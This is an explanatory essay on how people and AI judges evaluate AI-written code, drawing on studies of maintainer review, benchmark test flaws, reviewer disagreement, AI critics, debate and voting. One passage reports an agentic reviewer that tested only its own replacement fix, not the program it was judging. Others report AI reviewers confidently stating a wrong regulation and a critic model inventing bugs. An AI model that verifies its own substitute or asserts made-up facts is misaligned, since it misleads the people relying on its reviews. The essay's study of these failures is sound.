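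The prompts were also incomplete in a project that Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, gave to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. Over 14 prompts, each model wrote a program that compares species' DNA and arranges the species in a family tree. Each model made three attempts, and the researchers ran seven tests on all nine programs. None passed the test of the distances along the tree's branches. The prompts required these distances without explaining how to calculate them, and the test compared the results with a solution that one of the researchers had written.

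No program passed the test of similarity scores either. The prompt asked for a score for "each pair of species", and some programs also compared each species with itself. For a horse, a cow and a dog, that gives six scores instead of three. Szych and Schwerk call this a logical mistake, because comparing a species with itself is pointless here, but they acknowledge that the wording made the intention hard to work out.

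They also asked ten developers to read one program from each model. Six said they would rather work with Claude's, which had passed two of the seven tests, and four preferred DeepSeek's, which had passed five. The survey asked about qualities such as readability and comments, not about correctness, so this preference does not conflict with the test results. We can also infer almost nothing about what developers in general would prefer from a six-to-four split among ten people.

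### Working code that maintainers won't accept

A program can meet its specification and still not be good enough for the project it was written for. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests the human developers had written. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

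Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed, and the other three worked. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get one of the four ready. That's a rough guess by people who didn't maintain the projects, but it suggests that most of the objections weren't about correctness.

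In March 2026 METR reported a larger study with four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The AI patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

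The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised a fix their project had already merged, or an AI model's style. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. Yet they rated all the human-written patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way. So at least half of the patches they rejected were rated 80% or higher. This suggests that many of the rejections came from different standards for finishing touches, although a patch with one small bug might also be rated 80%.

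Because the maintainers were this strict with human work, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. From the two gaps we can work out the approximate averages:

| Average over the five models | Share of tasks |
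|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainer accepted the patch | 23% |
| Acceptance after adjustment | 33% |

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is still too large to be explained by chance.

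Maintainers rejected AI patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are clearly about correctness. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they rejected many of Opus 4's patches only for poor code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

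The reviews also differed from ordinary work. The maintainers couldn't see the automatic tests and style checks that these projects normally run on every change, though METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Without these checks, a maintainer might miss a fault or reject a patch out of caution, so the effect on the results is unclear. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches. But the models had one attempt each, while a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again. Today's models are much stronger than those in the study, so the gap may well have changed.

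We can't use the 68% to measure how far maintainers agree with each other, because METR gave each patch to only one of them. Someone on the project had already approved each human patch, but possibly after a long discussion, and the sample contains no patches that the project originally rejected. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's own strictness.

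Maintainers can also decide whether to merge code for reasons unrelated to how it behaves. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists reasons open-source maintainers closed changes they considered low-quality AI output. Some contributors had broken a project's policy on AI. Some maintainers opposed AI contributions on principle or gave no reason except that the code looked AI-written. Most closed the changes without comment. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that, of 8,106 fixes by AI agents, some remained unmerged because of timing or the project's workflow, while others failed tests or were incomplete.

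Reviewers also differ in whether they hold AI-written code to a stricter standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports how willing reviewers said they would be to accept a change without asking for an explanation, if it had passed its automatic checks. When the change only added tests, 81 people were less willing if AI had written it, and 39 were more willing. For refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, 146 were less willing and 21 were more willing. The researchers found no significant differences between reviewers with more and less experience.

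Splits over standards were common before AI models wrote much code. Some projects let reviewers score a change from −2 to +2. *Code Review as Decision-Making* describes a version in which −2 blocks the change, +2 means it is ready to merge, and +1 means the reviewer approves but wants somebody else to look. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) studied 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large software projects. Depending on the project, 15% to 37% of the patch versions they examined had both positive and negative scores.

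One Qt patch received +2 from one reviewer and −2 from another, who wanted it to cover more before it was merged. They argued for five days and never agreed. The author abandoned the patch a month later and sent no more to that part of Qt. But projects eventually merged 71% of the patches whose positive and negative scores were equally strong, some after revision and others when the timing was better.

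These reviewers could see each other's scores, unlike participants in a blinded survey. In 70% of the patches with opposing scores, the positive score came first, and Hirao and colleagues suggest that some reviewers felt pressure to raise objections before an approved patch was merged. Reviewers who couldn't see earlier scores might have disagreed less often, or on different patches.

### Rules that only some reviewers know

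An experiment with AI reviewers gives an idea of how splits over specialist knowledge look. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions, each of which broke a published convention in some industry. Four AI systems reviewed every function five times without being told the convention. The table gives the number of reviews, out of five, that found the bug:

| What the function does | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
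|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Finds the trading day for natural gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks the order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculates an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations, a system either found the bug every time or missed it every time. If the misses had been slips, another attempt would often have corrected them. The fuel function swapped the reserve fuel rules for jets and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30 and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. A majority vote would have approved the function. Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule in all five of its reviews.

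The systems all agreed on the diagnosis codes because none had learned that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. A unanimous verdict can therefore result from a gap in knowledge that the whole panel shares.

In an earlier experiment, Zietsman had accidentally left the conventions in the functions' descriptions, and had to remove them because the reviewers could compare the code with the text. A reviewer who reads the rule in the specification doesn't need specialist knowledge to find the fault. All the bugs were artificial, and two of the four systems used models from Anthropic. The experiment also had no human reviewers, who might look up an unfamiliar rule or admit that they didn't know it.

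### When tests and reviewers disagree

A reviewer may approve a patch that fails a test, or reject one that passes them all. Whether a reviewer is right to approve a patch despite a failed test depends on what the test checks and whether the specification asks for it. A reviewer who approved the faulty `median` function was wrong, because its description plainly covers lists with an even number of values. But the scikit-learn report didn't ask for a warning in particular words, so a reviewer could reasonably approve a patch without one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an even clearer case from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

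Maintainers in METR's 2026 study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This makes the tests look much fairer than they do in OpenAI's audit. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, and OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a model kept failing. A maintainer might also have rejected a patch for its style when the test had failed it unfairly, in which case the maintainer and the test would have appeared to agree.

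Even people who agree that a test is bad may disagree about why. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers judge each task before they saw an AI system's analysis. Their judgements overlapped with the problems the system had identified in 74% of cases. The engineers said the main problem was tests that checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI system.

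When a patch passes its tests but a reviewer rejects it, the tests may have missed a fault, or researchers may not have run enough of them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that models' scores were significantly too high because the benchmark ran only the test files that the original developer had changed.

The reference solution can also be wrong. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* describes a function for jansson, a library that handles structured data. According to its description, the function should return the number of elements in an object, or 0 if the input isn't an object. The human developer's version returns −1 when the input isn't an object. Since the function's return type can't hold negative numbers, the calling program would typically receive 4,294,967,295. Three AI models' versions returned 0 as described, although they had other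 errors and didn't compile. A reviewer who compared them only with the human version would have marked the 0 as a mistake.

A counterexample is an input for which the code gives a result that the specification forbids. One is enough to prove the code incorrect, even if every reviewer has approved it. With tests like those the PatchDiff audit generated, anyone can run the code instead of arguing about what it might do. But a test still needs an expected result that people accept, which is partly why the auditors left so many patches undecided.

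A counterexample helps with some disagreements about the `interest` function but not others. Running it from 20 January to 10 March corrects the reviewer who misread `.days`. Once somebody produces the 360-day rule, a result of $12,328.77 for the dollar loan proves the function wrong, even though four out of five reviewers had approved it. But a reviewer who expects callers to write 5 and one who expects 0.05 already agree on what the function returns for each, so they learn nothing new from running it. The same is true of the two reviewers who disagree about fractions of a penny. A vote could show which reading or standard more reviewers prefer, but the person who asked for the function might have wanted the other one.

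## What should be done with answers that stay unsure or split?

When reviewers are unsure or disagree about an answer, researchers can discard it, force a verdict by majority vote, keep every reviewer's label, or gather more evidence. Discarding the answer takes the least work, but it makes results look better than they are.

Imagine that three reviewers judge 100 AI-written answers, and experts later establish which answers were really correct:

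| | All three agree | Two against one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Majority verdict is right | 66 | 17 | 83 |

If researchers keep all 100 answers, the majority is right 83% of the time. If they discard the 30 disputed ones, the majority is right on about 66 of the remaining 70, or 94%. Accuracy rises because discarding the disputed answers removes most of the reviewers' mistakes, not because the reviewers have improved.

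The same thing happens when researchers use the remaining answers to test an AI judge. Suppose the judge is right about 90% of the undisputed answers and 50% of the disputed ones. It would score 90% on the 70 undisputed answers but 78% on all 100. The second score better predicts its accuracy in practice.

Discarding unsure or split answers is easier to defend when the request has no right answer, such as when a description doesn't say what the code should do with an empty list. Even then, readers need to know how many answers the researchers removed and why.

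Liu and colleagues removed more than half of the pairs of programs they collected for the human-preference part of CodePrefBench. They took 309 programming tasks, had a model write eight solutions to each, and picked the two whose text differed most. Three developers looked at each pair and chose the program they would use, or skipped the pair if they considered it a tie. After the researchers removed ties and conflicting choices, 145 pairs remained. That total doesn't show how many of the removed pairs were ties, where either program may do, and how many were conflicts, where developers may want different things.

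Some of the 145 agreements may also be due to chance. Three developers who chose at random, without skipping, would agree on a quarter of the pairs, or about 77. Suppose developers share a preference on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. Then about 90 of the 145 agreements would reflect shared preferences and 55 would be chance, and a model that predicted every shared preference correctly would still match the labels only 81% of the time. This estimate is rough because developers could skip, but it suggests that the best model's score of 71.7% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

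Keeping every label avoids these problems and takes almost no extra work. Researchers can still apply any voting rule later, or calculate how much the unsure answers could change a result. They can also check how reliable each kind of vote is. In the invented set, two-to-one votes are right 57% of the time (17 of 30), although a reader might expect 67% from the split, so forcing a verdict on those 30 answers is little better than tossing a coin. For preferences, the full set of labels may be the most useful result, because if 60% of developers prefer one program, further checking can't prove the other 40% wrong.

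### Evidence that could settle a dispute

More time helps a reviewer who hasn't finished checking, as many in Wen and colleagues' experiment may not have. It helps less if the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge. The developers who labelled CodePrefBench spent about a third longer on security tasks than on correctness tasks, but called most of the security pairs equally secure. Extra time is also expensive. Each task took 23.4 minutes of developers' time in total, which Liu and colleagues price at $6.10 even at California's minimum wage.

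Running the code can settle a dispute quickly if somebody picks the right input. This faulty function should return the largest whole number that divides both `a` and `b`:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    return gcd(a % b, b)
```

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude Haiku rejected the `gcd` function. The model traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)`, which keeps calling itself with the same arguments and never reaches an answer. It proposed changing the last line to `return gcd(b, a % b)`, which gives 7. Anyone who doubted the rejection could check it with a single call.

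In November 2026, Farrag had six AI models from different companies review short Python and Java functions. In one condition, Farrag also gave them the results of running the examples in each function's description. This lowered the share of correct programs they rejected by only 1.5 percentage points, and the effect was no longer clear after Farrag corrected faulty labels. Examples in a description usually show ordinary cases, which even faulty code often handles.

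Searching for an input on which two versions differ was more informative. When a model rejected a Python program labelled correct, Farrag ran that program and the model's proposed fix on the same automatically generated inputs. The outputs differed in 82 comparisons. The description allowed the input in 64 of them, and supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in two. Many of these inputs were cases that the examples left out, such as negative numbers or lists with repeated values.

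The auditors in the PatchDiff study also had inputs that produced different outputs, but they left 51 of 77 patches undecided. Farrag's functions were short and had written descriptions, so it was easier to tell which output was right. In a large project, someone may have to ask a maintainer.

At least one model rejected 135 programs that had passed the strongest tests available and were labelled correct. Farrag checked them all:

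| Result of the check | Programs |
|---|---|
| Faulty | 77 |
| Description ambiguous | 29 |
| No fault found | 23 |
| Earlier classification kept | 6 |

So in more than half of these disputes the label was wrong. Some of the faults were minor and appeared only at numeric limits, such as when a number is too large for Java to store. The ambiguous cases needed a better description rather than more testing. Another task has an error in its description. The program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, but the example gives 4 for an input of 5. Since 4 factorial is 24, which isn't divisible by 5, no program can satisfy both the description and the example.

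A reviewer that is allowed to run code may still not test the program it is judging. Farrag also had GPT-6.2 Astra review 300 programs as a coding agent. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running a fix can show that the fix works, but not that the original program was broken. The model caught all 157 faulty programs, but it also rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct.

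### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some answers require knowledge from several fields, so no single specialist can confirm them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use experts who can only say which answers are wrong. For instance, a cardiologist may be certain that a patient's illness isn't a heart problem without knowing what it is.

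The method works for multiple-choice questions. Suppose an AI model has to decide whether each of many crashes came from a program's database, network, payment system or display. For each crash, researchers pick one of four specialists at random and ask only whether the cause lies in that specialist's area. A "yes" identifies the cause, and a "no" rules out one option.

Now consider the crashes where the specialist said "no". If the model's answer is right, it can't be the option that the specialist ruled out. If the model's answer is wrong, it is one of three wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them. The model therefore avoids the ruled-out option two thirds of the time when it is wrong. If *A* is the model's accuracy and *q* is how often it avoids the ruled-out option, then

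*q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × 2/3

which rearranges to *A* = 3*q* − 2. A model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time is right about 70% of the time. For *K* options, the formula is *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Ruling out one option gives less information than a full answer, so researchers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels for the same precision. With four options (*K* = 4) and an accuracy of 70% (*A* = 0.7), about 386 of these labels give the same precision as 100 full answers. Researchers also need to choose the specialist at random. If they sent every crash that looked like a database problem to the database specialist, the three wrong options would no longer be equally likely to be ruled out, and the estimate could be badly off.

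The method estimates how often a model is right without settling each disputed case. It adds nothing when the only options are "correct" and "incorrect", because ruling out one establishes the other. But the underlying idea still applies to code, since a single fault is enough to reject a program. A security specialist can reject a program without understanding its tax calculations. Approving a program is harder, because each specialist can vouch for only one part and any of them can raise a false alarm. If four specialists each wrongly reject 5% of correct programs, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 19%.

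### Discussion and AI critics

Discussion helps when one reviewer knows something the others don't, such as the 360-day rule for dollar loans. It can also persuade reviewers to agree on a wrong answer. In the Google study by Shi and colleagues, the shared requirements that came out of a discussion made reviewers agree more, but did not necessarily make their verdicts more accurate. It is safer to record each reviewer's label before a discussion, because five matching labels collected afterwards may reflect one person's opinion.

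Reviewers can also get help from an AI critic, a model that looks for faults and explains them. OpenAI tested one, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Its training relied on bugs that people had helped insert into code, according to Liu and colleagues. OpenAI reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and that people preferred its critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors.

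CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human judgement reduced these false reports, and people working with CriticGPT still caught about as many bugs as it did alone. Farrag cites the same study as finding that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or focus on trivial ones. The comments in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, which didn't make reviewers more accurate, described what the code did, whereas a critique names a possible fault for the reviewer to check.

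A study from May 2026 tested whether a debate helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model's answer. All the judges were AI models, so its results may not apply to people. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a problem and argue for its solution. In the debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that had solved the problem. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers:

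| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, but in only one of the three on code. The changes in the other two pairings were small and could easily be chance. Even in the code pairing where debate clearly helped, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions.

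In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of the cases where its verdict was correct. With a critic, it had done so in only 16% to 31% of them. Five pairings are too few to be sure that the critic's ability and the judge's checking explain why some pairings succeeded and others didn't.

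The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. If people respond similarly, a team with a disputed patch would do better to get one independent critique and check it than to hold a long debate. The Qt reviewers' failure to agree after five days of argument is consistent with this.

### Can AI judges replace the vote?

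AI judges are cheap enough to use on every answer. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), earlier research found that their scores can track human scores fairly closely, but that the agreement varies by task.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that are now old. The best of them, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests and rejected 28% of those that passed. It rejected a higher share of the Java functions written by people, 47%, although all of them had passed.

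The researchers conclude that the models underrate human-written code, but part of this bias comes from how they measured it. They subtracted the test results from the models' verdicts. Every human-written function had passed its tests, so the models could only underrate those functions, while they could only overrate the AI-written functions that had failed. The gap between 47% and 28% avoids this bias, but it may partly reflect how hard the problems were. The human-written functions covered every problem, while the AI-written functions that passed covered only those that at least one model had solved.

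GPT-4-turbo's verdicts also depended on details that didn't affect what the code did. Crupi and colleagues rewrote correct functions that the model had accepted, keeping their behaviour the same, for example by renaming a variable or swapping one kind of loop for another. The model then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

Newer models reject far fewer of the programs labelled correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models such as GPT-4o rejected an average of 41.9% of them. Farrag repeated the experiment on the same Python programs, with the same scoring, and six newer models rejected 14.9%. Many of those rejections were justified because the programs were faulty. For one of the three Python benchmarks, the released code for checking the labels had never run the tests.

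With corrected labels for the Python and Java programs, the six models accepted 1.0% of faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because Farrag looked for wrong labels mainly among the programs that models had rejected. The functions were also short and came from public benchmarks that the models may have seen in training.

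Even a low rate of false rejection matters when most code is correct. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, the models would reject about 9.9 of the faulty ones and 3.3 of the correct ones, so about one rejection in four would be a mistake. Some models were also much stricter than others. Before the final corrections, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of the programs labelled correct, while GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. The result of a vote among AI judges could therefore depend heavily on which models take part.

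Developers could also let an AI judge decline to answer. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested this with a system that picks which of two programs is correct by asking a list of questions about each. When it asks the same questions about both, the answers rarely distinguish the programs, so the researchers withheld its verdict in those cases. The system was right on 20.7% of all comparisons and 36.9% of the half it still answered.

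This is the same effect as in the invented set of 100 answers. For every 100 comparisons, the system gave about 21 right answers before the change and 19 after it. The small model inside the system was right on 73.4% of all comparisons when the researchers asked it directly which program was correct. Declining to answer is still useful if it helps people find the cases that need their attention, but in this system it didn't produce more right answers.

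Disagreement between models can also show where people are needed. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, asked three models to label the purpose of recorded code changes, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature. These labels don't concern correctness, but the pattern of agreement is still relevant. The models' agreement with each other (kappa 0.84) was higher than their agreement with human labels (0.69 to 0.71), most of which came from one of the researchers. On 618 changes with a human label, the models did as follows:

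| The three models | Changes | Majority matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 521 | 86.0% |
| Two against one | 94 | 54.3% |
| All differ | 3 | No majority |

When two models outvoted the third, their answer matched the human label only about half the time. That is better than guessing among the four categories, but the outvoted model matched the human label in 36.2% of these cases. The human labels were also imperfect. Two people who labelled the same 100 changes agreed with a kappa of 0.68, which is about as well as the models agreed with people.

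If we treat the human labels as right, the majority vote was right on about 81% of all changes. If a person decided the 97 changes on which the models disagreed, about one in six, this would rise to 88%. The remaining errors would be the 73 changes on which all three models gave the same wrong label. To catch errors like these, people would also have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.
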